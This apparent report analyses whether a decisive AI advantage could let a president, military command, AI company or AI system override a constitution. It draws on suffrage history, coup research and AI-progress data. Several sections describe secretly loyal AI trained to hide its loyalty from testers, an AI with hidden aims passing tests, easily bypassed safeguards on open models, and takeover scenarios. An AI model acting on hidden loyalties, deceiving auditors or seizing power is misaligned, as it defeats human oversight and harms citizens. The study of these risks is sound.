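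A simplified model in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) suggests why. Suppose workers can earn 10 in the formal economy or 6 in the informal one. An elite in power can take everything they earn formally but only half of what they earn informally, so they work informally and keep 3. A revolution would certainly succeed but would destroy part of the economy. Workers would revolt if it left each person with more than 3, which means if it destroyed less than 70 per cent of the economy. In that case the elite extends the vote, because workers would not believe a promise of lower taxes. Anything that makes revolt less destructive for workers, or makes the elite need them more, should make the elite more likely to extend the vote.

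Several countries linked the vote to military service. When Sweden extended conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and most men gained the vote in 1909. Britain introduced conscription in 1916. Its 1918 reform gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from age 19, but denied it to many conscientious objectors for five years. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, by a constitutional amendment that the states ratified in about a hundred days. The argument that people old enough to fight were old enough to vote helped the amendment pass both supermajority stages.

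In other cases, conscription and wider voting rights did not go together. Prussia had conscription from 1814, but until 1918 it weighted votes for its parliament by how much tax people paid. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but did not hold elections to a national parliament until 1906, after a revolution. Britain greatly extended the vote in 1867 and 1884 without a conscript army. Women in many countries gained the vote without a duty to fight. Conscription also spread alongside factories, schools, trade unions and socialist parties, any of which could have strengthened the demand for votes.

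The evidence is better for popular pressure in general than for military service in particular. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports strong evidence that democratic reforms follow temporary economic downturns and are more likely after large-scale popular mobilisation. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a worldwide study of suffrage, Przeworski similarly found that the lower classes mostly gained the vote when they posed a threat, while parties gave it to women mainly to win elections. A threat can come from strikers as well as trained soldiers, so these findings do not isolate the effect of armies.

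The effect of military technology on the size of armies is clearer. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways allowed states to move and supply enormous armies, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth century.

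Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, but neither has taken the vote from the people it no longer drafts. This suggests that the right to vote does not depend only on a state's need for soldiers. Voters may have kept it because they had by then built parties and unions that could defend their rights, so the formal right to vote had given them actual power. Another possible reason is that governments still depended on them as workers and taxpayers.

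## What would count as a decisive AI advantage

A decisive AI advantage is a lead in AI so large that its holder would gain by overriding the constitution even if everyone whose consent it requires resisted together. An actor that far ahead might need very few people as soldiers, workers or taxpayers.

The compliance condition makes this more exact. In the earlier example, a party that has just won an election gets 64 by obeying the rules and 100*w* − *C* by trying to override them, where *w* is its chance of success and *C* is its loss from trying. The table uses invented figures for *w* and *C*.

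| The party's AI lead | Its opponents | Chance of success | Cost | Value of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All resist | 0.2 | 30 | −10 |
| None | Some stay home | 0.5 | 20 | 30 |
| Modest | All resist | 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Modest | Some stay home | 0.8 | 15 | 65 |
| Large | All resist | 0.9 | 20 | 70 |

Only the large lead is decisive, because it makes overriding worth more than 64 even when all the opponents resist. The modest lead is still dangerous, because once some opponents don't resist, a party with that lead does better to override, while a party with no lead would do better to obey.

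Whether a lead is decisive also depends on what its holder gets by obeying the constitution. Suppose a lead gives a president a 0.7 chance of beating united opponents at a cost of 25, so that overriding the constitution is worth 45. The president would obey after winning an election, when obeying is worth 64, but not after losing one, when obeying is worth 36.

Most coups do not require a decisive advantage, because plotters can win by convincing others that they have already won. Tom Davidson, who studies AI strategy at the research institute Forethought, told Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that the same could be true of military AI. If a tenth of the systems secretly obeyed the plotters, the plotters would only need the rest to do nothing during the crisis. They would lose to a united army, so they depend on their opponents failing to coordinate.

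A company with the most popular AI model, or even a monopoly, may make a great deal of money, but it must comply with a court-ordered break-up unless it can also resist the state. A legislative majority is not a decisive AI advantage either. Nuevas Ideas rewrote El Salvador's constitution because it had the votes, and it did not need AI to do so.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" sounds similar, but it means a position strong enough for complete world domination, according to a definition cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could gain a decisive military advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, only if the AI undermined other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear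 weapons. A president who wants to override the constitution doesn't have to disarm other countries. The leader of a small country could therefore have a decisive AI advantage over its citizens while the country remained weak internationally.

Katzke and Futerman expect the few people who control such a system to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well. Whether they would depends on how many people have to agree before anyone can use it. If using it required the consent of a president, a legislature and a court, and each could really refuse, the country might dominate its rivals without any one person in it being able to override the constitution.

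### Who could hold it

In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Free Systems, 2026), the political economist Andrew Hall distinguishes three kinds of AI dictatorship. In the first, a company becomes too powerful to regulate, compete with or resist. In the second, a government uses AI to watch, predict and control its people so effectively that opposition becomes impossible. In the third, an AI system pursues its own goals and people cannot stop it. In the second kind, either a head of government or a military command could hold the advantage, and the two can work against each other. In 2024, for example, some South Korean officers slowed President Yoon's martial law operation.

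A head of government already has legal authority over the ministries and armed forces, and usually has substantial public support. Davidson thinks this spares a president one obstacle that a company would face, though he sees arguments both ways about which kind of takeover is more likely. A president can openly order military AI to obey the president and claim that this is how command should work, so there is no secret to uncover. But a head of government usually has no models of their own, and the government would have to intervene heavily in a company's work to get exclusive access to the best ones. A supplier that can refuse to serve the government is in effect a veto player, but its consent is independent only if the government cannot force it to cooperate.

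Military commanders have weapons and a chain of command but no accepted claim to govern, and their soldiers may refuse orders. They need the rest of society to keep the country running. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that handed back power after dissatisfaction spread. Commanders also depend on whoever supplies and sets up their AI. Davidson thinks that people on the technical side of procurement may be better placed than senior officers to change whose orders the systems follow.

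An AI company's leaders have the newest models before anyone else and the staff who understand them, but no army, police force or legal authority over the public. In 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were already worried about this kind of power, and warned Elon Musk against a structure in which he could "become a dictator if you chose to". Hall argues that a developer whose systems could outthink regulators and shape public opinion might escape the lawsuits and regulation that restrain a drug company. Even so, police can find its data centres, enter them and switch off the power, unless the company can persuade them not to or stop them.

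Filan asked why arms manufacturers haven't used their weapons to take power. Davidson knew of no case where one had, and gave two reasons. The weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the armed forces and committed to the law, and several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and the need to conspire would be less of an obstacle if only one, two or three companies had the most powerful AI. Companies have occasionally arranged coups, but Davidson said these were normally rich American firms operating in very poor countries.

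A company would also have to train its AI to hide its loyalty to the company from customers and most of the company's own employees, because an army would be unlikely to buy weapons that openly obeyed their supplier. Someone might uncover the loyalty years later by testing a stored copy of the AI. Davidson also expects armed forces to use many specialised AI systems and to check their suppliers' work. A company might find it very hard to keep control of hundreds of such systems, even if its own general model had designed them.

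An AI system holds no political office, and it runs on machines that people own and supply with electricity. But it might gain access to whatever people connect it to, and many copies of it might work at once. Amadori and colleagues describe a range of possible takeovers, from a system that cooperates until it suddenly seizes power to people gradually handing over economic and political functions. The compliance condition is hard to apply here because nobody knows what such a system would gain by obeying a constitution, and the threat of prison or electoral defeat might not deter it.

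People who think they hold the advantage may be wrong. Filan suggests that a company able to give its AI a hidden loyalty should worry that the AI already has a hidden aim of its own. Davidson isn't convinced, because he expects that a company with a large research effort could train an AI to pass particular tests long before an AI could work out for itself how to pass tests it had never seen. But he agrees that a company with serious doubts about its AI would hesitate to push for its use in the armed forces.

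An alliance between a president with an army and a company with the best AI models could supply what each lacks, and together they might have a decisive advantage. If the president can command the company's owners, the public loses the safeguard that their separation seemed to provide.

### How a lead could become decisive

Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power. The doctrine depends on AI that can do most of the work of improving AI. On this view, once a company has such systems, its lead can only grow, so nobody can catch up.

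Fast progress at a steady rate does not widen the leader's relative advantage. Suppose two companies are on the same path, one six months behind the other, and the amount of useful work their AI can do doubles every four months. The leader's AI can always do nearly three times as much as the follower's. If progress speeds up so that the doubling takes one month, the same six-month lag lets the leader's AI do 64 times as much. If progress then stops at some limit, the follower reaches it six months later and the lead disappears. The danger is therefore greatest while progress is accelerating, and the leader would have to act during that time or find another way to stop the follower from catching up.

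AI research can keep accelerating only if each doubling of AI's ability speeds up research by more than it increases the research needed for the next doubling. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because the easy discoveries come first. If each doubling also doubles the rate at which AI does research, the next one takes three-quarters as long. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third less than 7, and the total never exceeds 48 months, however many follow. In practice something, such as electricity or chips, would run out first. But if each doubling makes research only 1.4 times as fast, because AI has to wait for experiments to finish, the next one takes about 7 per cent longer and progress slows down.

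Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by two of its researchers and seven other economists. The paper examines whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". It avoids using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any such feedback and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate. The most uncertain quantity in its model is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable. Shortages of data, computing power or experiments could make an acceleration fizzle out, but the paper does not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It describes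 its own numerical estimates as very loose.

Exclusive access could make a short lead more useful. Davidson points out that a company has this by default, since its staff can use a model before outsiders can. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed in a chart from an OpenAI report that the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from around $150 a day in July to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that employees got access in late July to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it to themselves for several weeks.

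A company can also decide who else gets early access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic's partners had already been using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, takes the rise as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale. Someone who found these vulnerabilities first and kept quiet could have used them to break into other people's systems.

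A third route is economic growth. Suppose an AI company produces 2 per cent of a country's output and the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. If the company doubles its output every year, it produces as much as everyone else combined in about six years. At 30 per cent growth a year, this takes about seventeen years, which gives successive governments time to tax it, regulate it or break it up. The company would also have to use its wealth to buy the means to resist the state, as the English landowners and merchants who challenged the Crown did.

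*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models economic growth when research is automated. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to unlimited growth within six years. This result is for the economy as a whole and doesn't show whether one company would capture the gains or thousands would share them.

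Institutions might not keep up with growth at that speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Four years between elections would then contain as much change as forty do now, but people would not think or negotiate ten times faster. In Powell's theory, a sudden shift of this kind also makes bargaining fail.

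### Why leads may stay small

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a country could gain a decisive military advantage through gradual progress, because rivals would see it coming and could steal the technology, build their own or attack. Opponents at home have milder options if they act early. A legislature can ban exclusive military contracts or fund a second supplier while the leading company still has to obey the law. Gradual gains also spread, and when a technology has many uses, an actor can stay competitive by applying it well even if someone else developed it first.

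Others expect AI research to meet more friction as it speeds up. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI will become central to its own development, but that adding computing power and agents also adds waste and repetition. It still predicts socially destabilising changes within a few years, but with progress closer to linear than exponential. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that companies need people to permit, adopt and integrate their systems, and that faster internal research does not remove these bottlenecks.

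Physical work may slow progress further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself predicts less explosive progress where researchers need slow or expensive experiments, as in drug development. Epoch AI's JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that predictions about nanotechnology and similar inventions often consider how capable AI will become but neglect how hard the inventions are to build. Such delays matter more for a company that hopes to manufacture an army than for a president, who already has one and may only need software to run it.

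Political skill could also develop later than technical skill. Davidson expects AI to learn strategic planning more slowly than coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically. In a test by Epoch AI, models that played a complex board game repeatedly showed little evidence of learning from experience, and a coup is much harder to practise than a board game. But Davidson thinks a president who gets the armed forces' AI to obey may not need a brilliant strategy.

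The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies because organisations had to learn how to use them. Amadori and colleagues call a broader group of similar views the "replacement doctrine". People who hold these views expect AI to take over some or most human tasks, but not to produce weapons that would let one actor defeat all the others. Some of them still worry about concentrated power and mass manipulation.

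If AI is a normal technology, a company or an AI system is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage soon, because it would have to acquire so much that it lacks. A president who is already strong may need much less. Suppose a president has a 0.85 chance of beating united opponents and loses 25 by fighting them, so that overriding is worth 60 and obeying is worth 64. If ordinary surveillance software reduces that loss to 15, overriding is worth 70, which is more than obeying. The software doesn't need to be superhuman, as long as the president's opponents have nothing comparable.

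### The gaps between developers in late 2026

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Between February 2024 and mid-2026 the leading model changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some of these changes may be a company overtaking its own model.

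Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. For scale, Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two earlier OpenAI models, at about 8 points.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. AISI found that it performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. CAISI agreed about its cyber abilities but judged it closer overall to GPT-5.2, from December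 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's overall estimate of the cyber gap has narrowed from an earlier range of six to ten months.

| Comparison | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber ability | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
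| Open-weight and closed models, cyber ability | 4–7 months | The Decoder |
| Chinese and US models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

These gaps are small, which is evidence that no developer has pulled far ahead yet. But a lag of a few months would matter much more if progress sped up. The gaps are mostly measured between publicly available models, so they may understate the lead of a company that keeps a better model for its own staff. Seven weeks at the top is also longer than most coups last. South Korea's emergency martial law ended after about six hours, although plotters usually need months beforehand to put their allies in place.

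An opposition party can use an open-weight model even if the government and every company refuse to serve the party. But a party that runs a few hundred copies is no match for a company that runs millions of copies of the same model. Open models also help plotters, because nobody controls who uses them, and AISI found that people could easily get around the models' safeguards.

None of these figures measures the ability to override a state. The index combines scores on tasks such as mathematics and programming, and a model could gain many points without making military officers more willing to arrest legislators. Cyber tests come closer, since an attacker might disable communications or payments, but breaking into a simulated network falls far short of controlling a country. The figures also compare developers only with each other. Even if two companies are only weeks apart, a country's legislature,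 courts and unions might be using models that are years old, or none. To judge whether a president or company was close to a decisive advantage, researchers would need to know how far ahead of those institutions it was, and how many soldiers, officials and suppliers it still depended on.

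## The argument that decisive AI advantage dissolves the balance

A leader who no longer needed soldiers, officials or taxpayers might lose little by breaking a supermajority rule. The argument that advanced AI could put someone in that position has five premises:

1. The cost premise: a threshold binds a strong actor only through the costs that others can impose.
2. The dependence premise: those costs come from the actor's need for soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, and from people's ability to resist together.
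3. The replacement premise: advanced AI can do the work of the people the actor needs, and can disrupt joint resistance.
4. The control premise: the number of people who control that AI can be smaller than the number whose consent the constitution requires.
5. The motive premise: somebody who controls the AI would want to use it.

If all five are true, raising the threshold from two-thirds to nine-tenths would make no difference, because the leader could ignore a vote of any size.

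In the earlier example, permanent control of the state is worth 100. Suppose AI gives its holder a 0.9 chance of winning a fight and cuts the cost of fighting to 5. Overriding the constitution is then worth 85. The holder obeys only if obeying is worth at least that much, so a rule that leaves more than 15 for everyone else cannot be self-enforcing. A party that has just won an election would prefer to obey only if it expected to win at least five of every six later elections.

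The others still have some bargaining power. They expect at most 10 from a fight, so both sides would do better with a settlement that left the others between 10 and 15. But if the holder's chance of winning rises to 0.99 and the cost falls to 1, such a settlement can leave them at most 2. A holder whose AI is still improving also has Powell's commitment problem, since nobody will believe a promise to keep leaving the others 15 when 2 would be enough.

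### Duty as a cost of its own

The compliance condition also depends on the value of obeying, which the cost premise leaves out. Suppose the party that just won an election has an even chance of winning a fight that would cost it nothing. Overriding is worth 50 and obeying is worth 64, so the party obeys. But its chance is only even because other people could defeat it, so the premise still holds here if "costs" includes the risk of losing.

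A sense of duty is harder to account for, because someone who thinks it wrong to break the rule loses something by breaking it whatever other people do. With AI, the party gains 21 by overriding after an election victory (85 instead of 64). Its leaders would obey out of duty only if a clear conscience were worth more than 21 to them, which is more than the value of the next two terms in power (19).

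Leaders do sometimes decline to use power they could have. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the example of George Washington and most later US presidents, who chose not to seek a third term. It also mentions the Senate filibuster, which lets a minority of senators delay a bill and has survived even though a simple majority could abolish it. Self-interest may explain its survival just as well, because senators in the majority expect to need the filibuster when they are in the minority.

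A leader who gives an unlawful order now needs thousands of people to carry it out, and any of them may refuse out of a sense of duty. If machines that always obey replace those people, only the leader's own sense of duty can prevent the unlawful act.

### Why the powerful look after other people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. They argue that AI able to do people's work would remove the incentive to invest in people, a loss they call the intelligence curse.

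The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil has little financial reason to build schools. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and people still have to extract it.

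Some countries escape the resource curse. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 in 2010. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that attributes the generosity of rulers like Oman's to credible threats of revolt. That supports the dependence premise, since these rulers gave most when their people could threaten them.

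Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, looks like a better counterexample because it has shared its oil wealth without any threat of revolt. However, it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and the state still needs its people's taxes because oil supplies only about 30 per cent of its revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine also cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those already fairly democratic avoided the damage. If AI works like oil, the institutions a country has before AI arrives could matter a great deal.

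*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted. Von Knebel concludes that elites shared power largely because they needed soldiers and educated workers. Automation could remove both needs, while greater inequality would give elites more to lose from redistribution. The review focuses on transitions that rulers led or assisted rather than on revolutions, so it provides little evidence about how much popular revolt matters. Von Knebel also warns that democracy is so recent that researchers have few cases to compare.

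No historical case directly tests the dependence premise. Governments that gave up conscription still needed workers and taxpayers. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people influence a state openly, for example by voting, and also indirectly, because it cannot run without them. The indirect influence is easy to overlook because every state has been subject to it. The premise is plausible, but its supporters are extrapolating from rulers who needed people somewhat less to a ruler who would not need them at all.

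### Replacing the people who can refuse

Singular loyalty means an AI system obeys one person or small group instead of the law or an institution. Davidson and colleagues consider what would follow if such systems surpassed the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and could control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run one million to ten billion systems, each equivalent to a person, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of ten thousand.

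They do not think AI would be loyal to leaders by default, because officials and the public would probably press for systems that obey the law, especially in the armed forces. But leaders have an interest in loyal systems and the authority to ask for them. In one of their scenarios, a country threatened by a rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots then obey illegal orders.

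In another scenario, a popular president announces AI systems for the whole executive branch that put presidential directives first and check only minimally for legality. Some officials resign in protest, and a court under pressure lets the plan go ahead. Resignations usually hurt a government because it loses the officials' work, but here they do the president very little harm, since the plan was to replace those officials anyway.

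If the AI refused unlawful orders, automation would make the army harder to misuse, which would reverse this premise. In the earlier example, ten human units that each had a 90 per cent chance of obeying would all obey about 35 per cent of the time. Ten copies of one AI model will probably all respond in the same way, so the chance that all ten obey is about the same as the chance that one does. If that chance is 5 per cent, the AI is safer than the human units, but if it is above 35 per cent, the human units are safer, even if each of them is more likely to obey than the model.

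Making AI refuse reliably is difficult, even for developers who want it to. Laws, instructions and moral norms can conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves may disagree about what is legal. An AI system may also know less about its situation than a soldier would, and Davidson and colleagues note that people could give it false information about recent events. A colonel ordered to clear a legislature can turn on the television and see a vote in progress, but a system that receives all its information from the president's office might believe it was removing armed intruders.

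AI could make a coup possible without replacing every soldier, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But a leader who wants to govern afterwards also needs tax revenue, electricity and administration. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could make the state less dependent on people for these too. As AI produced more of a country's output, more tax would come from AI profits and less from wages, which have made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century.

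This part of the premise is the furthest from being true. Von Knebel notes that countries still compete for skilled engineers and doubts that drones will entirely replace military personnel in the near term. A president could plausibly have an automated strike force many years before an automated tax office, power grid and food supply. During those years, workers could still cause serious disruption by going on strike.

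### Surveillance and persuasion

Rulers can also avoid the consequences of a violation by stopping people from acting together. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to improve surveillance so much that a state might predict and shut down unrest before it became effective. This would be close to Andrew Hall's picture of a government-run AI dictatorship. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI will help draft and interpret laws that few citizens can understand, which would make violations harder to recognise.

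A ruler might instead persuade people not to resist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI changes people's minds in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to either an AI model or a human persuader. A comparison group chatted with AI about something non-political. The conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes.

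The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing, and the best performers in each expert group won up to £1,000. AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
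| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers, although their firm had worked for the charity for seven years.

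Speed and volume seem to explain AI's advantage in persuasion. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

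Most of the effect faded. Between five and ten months later, the shift AI had produced had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' shift had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. This limits how much one conversation could permanently change a country's politics, but a ruler trying to get past a constitutional threshold may only need people to stay at home for a few days.

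Small shifts matter most when a society is close to a tipping point. In the earlier example with three groups, each group resists only if it thinks the chance that both others will join is above one in six. If it gives each of them a 0.45 chance of joining, the chance that both join is about 0.20, so it resists. If propaganda lowers each estimate to 0.40, the chance that both join falls to 0.16, and it does not resist. A much larger fall, from 0.9 to 0.5, would still leave that chance at 0.25, so all three groups would resist.

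These experiments do not show that AI could talk people out of defending their constitution, because the participants were paid volunteers discussing ordinary policies with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may have less of an advantage over people the audience already knows and trusts. A union branch secretary who has known the members for ten years would be a much harder opponent than a stranger canvassing by chat. Campaigners also have to get people to take part in a conversation, which more persuasive AI doesn't make easier.

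They also think persuasive AI could either concentrate influence or spread it. Rich organisations might get better systems, and even if everyone had equal access, the suppliers could decide which positions their models argue for. Cheap access would instead help small charities and local activists compete with well-funded rivals.

### AI that helps people resist

AI could also make it easier for citizens to organise. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can reach an efficient outcome by bargaining when bargaining takes little time or money. Millions of people cannot negotiate with one another directly, but AI agents acting for them might be able to.

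In Weingast's game, bargaining between groups could protect a constitution. When the ruler takes from group A and pays group B, A gets 2 and B gets 9. If they resist together, each gets 7, so B prefers to do nothing. But if A pays B 3 for helping to resist, A ends up with 4 and B with 10, so both do better than if B does nothing.

The ruler can raise his offer to B, but he cannot profitably outbid A. A would pay up to 5 for B's help, bringing B's total to 12. To match that, the ruler would have to pay B 3 more than before, leaving himself 5. He gets 6 by respecting both groups, so he does better to leave A alone. The two groups can therefore protect each other even if they meet the ruler only once.

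The deal works only if B believes A will pay. AI agents could help by holding the money until both groups had acted, but the ruler might seize it or cut off the agents' communications. More importantly, the calculation holds only if the two groups can defeat the ruler by uniting. Even perfect organisation would not stop someone with a decisive AI advantage, so helping citizens bargain is most useful against a ruler with a modest lead.

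### Narrow control

An amendment in the 300-seat chamber needs the consent of 200 people, but an AI system may take instructions from a single person. Davidson and colleagues describe two ways a small group could gain this kind of control, besides having AI systems that openly obey a leader.

A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve its users while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to arrange this. Doing so unnoticed would be very hard at present, because training a prominent model takes many people. If AI took over the research, fewer people would be there to notice. Secretly loyal systems might then pass their loyalty on to systems they helped build, including ones that an army later bought.

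Careful testing or examination of the training data might reveal an AI's secret loyalty. But outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were checking, or too little access to its systems. An army that bought from several independent suppliers would be safer, unless the suppliers had all relied on the same compromised model.

Exclusive access means that a few people can use powerful AI that nobody else has. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and governments may merge the remaining ones for security reasons. Faster AI research could also turn a short lead into a large one. They cite Davidson's forecast of a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone will produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated.

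Access could also narrow inside a company. Managers may restrict the most dangerous abilities to a few staff while chief executives demand full access for themselves. Researchers need the best models to do their jobs today, but a company whose AI did the research would have less reason to give anyone else access. Outsiders might not know how capable the company's internal systems were.

The best reply to the control premise is that rivals with similar AI can retaliate when ordinary people no longer can. In late 2026, leading developers were only weeks or months apart. Davidson and colleagues themselves cite data showing that four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have since. They still expect the number of leading developers to shrink, but accept that cheaper methods, theft and the prospect of profit could increase it.

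The history of weapons shows that the cost of a technology affects how widely power is spread. Drago and Laine describe how scarce bronze gave power to small groups of chariot-riding warriors, until iron became available and states could arm large numbers of infantry. AI would be more like iron if many groups could afford systems near the frontier. Von Knebel mentions a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state actors, which would make governments warier of their citizens. Their spread would also arm terrorists and criminals, so it is an unattractive way to restore the balance.

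Even without competing suppliers, control would be more widely shared if several independent bodies had to approve certain uses of a system. The premise that control will be narrow is therefore partly a prediction about how people will choose to set up these systems.

### Motive and abundance

Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible power grabs begin with someone who wants only moderate power. That person may be ambitious or committed to an ideology, or may sincerely believe that leaving AI to others would cause a catastrophe. The last motive is the hardest to guard against, because a conscientious person may have it. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

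The argument requires only one leader who is willing to use the advantage to seize power, and the chance of getting one rises with each new leader. If each leader has a 5 per cent chance of being willing, the chance that at least one of twenty is willing is about 64 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, it is about 18 per cent. These figures assume that the opportunity remains open throughout. Davidson and colleagues point out that some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so removing the opportunity would also reduce the number who were willing.

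If AI makes a country enormously rich, the AI's holder may not need to take anything from anyone. Suppose the total at stake grows from 100 to 1,000, while the holder's chance of winning a fight is still 0.9 and the fight still costs 5. Overriding the rule is now worth 895, so a rule can leave everyone else up to 105. That is 10.5 per cent of the total, down from 15 per cent, but it is more than the entire economy was worth before. A leader who already has 895 might not think the remaining 105 is worth fighting for.

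Drago and Laine agree that abundance could cushion people against losing power, but they doubt it would make them secure. They think greed and competition between states have no natural limit, since tensions have risen even as the world has become richer than ever. Competing states might also cut what they give to citizens to spend more on AI.

A very rich ruler can easily give people food, housing and medicine, because these gifts don't threaten the ruler's position. Letting 101 legislators block an amendment might threaten it, since they could use their veto against the ruler. Abundance therefore gives the ruler a reason to be generous but much less reason to accept a supermajority rule, so citizens could be comfortable and still depend on the ruler's goodwill.

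### Losing control without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Companies would replace workers with AI because their competitors were doing so, and governments would use it to cut administrative costs and keep up with other states. Each step might look sensible, and services might even improve.

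Over time, however, the economy, the state and cultural life would need people less and respond to them less. These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that gained from automation would have more money to lobby for weaker regulation, which would help them automate further. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to meet their basic needs, and that nobody yet has a convincing plan to prevent it.

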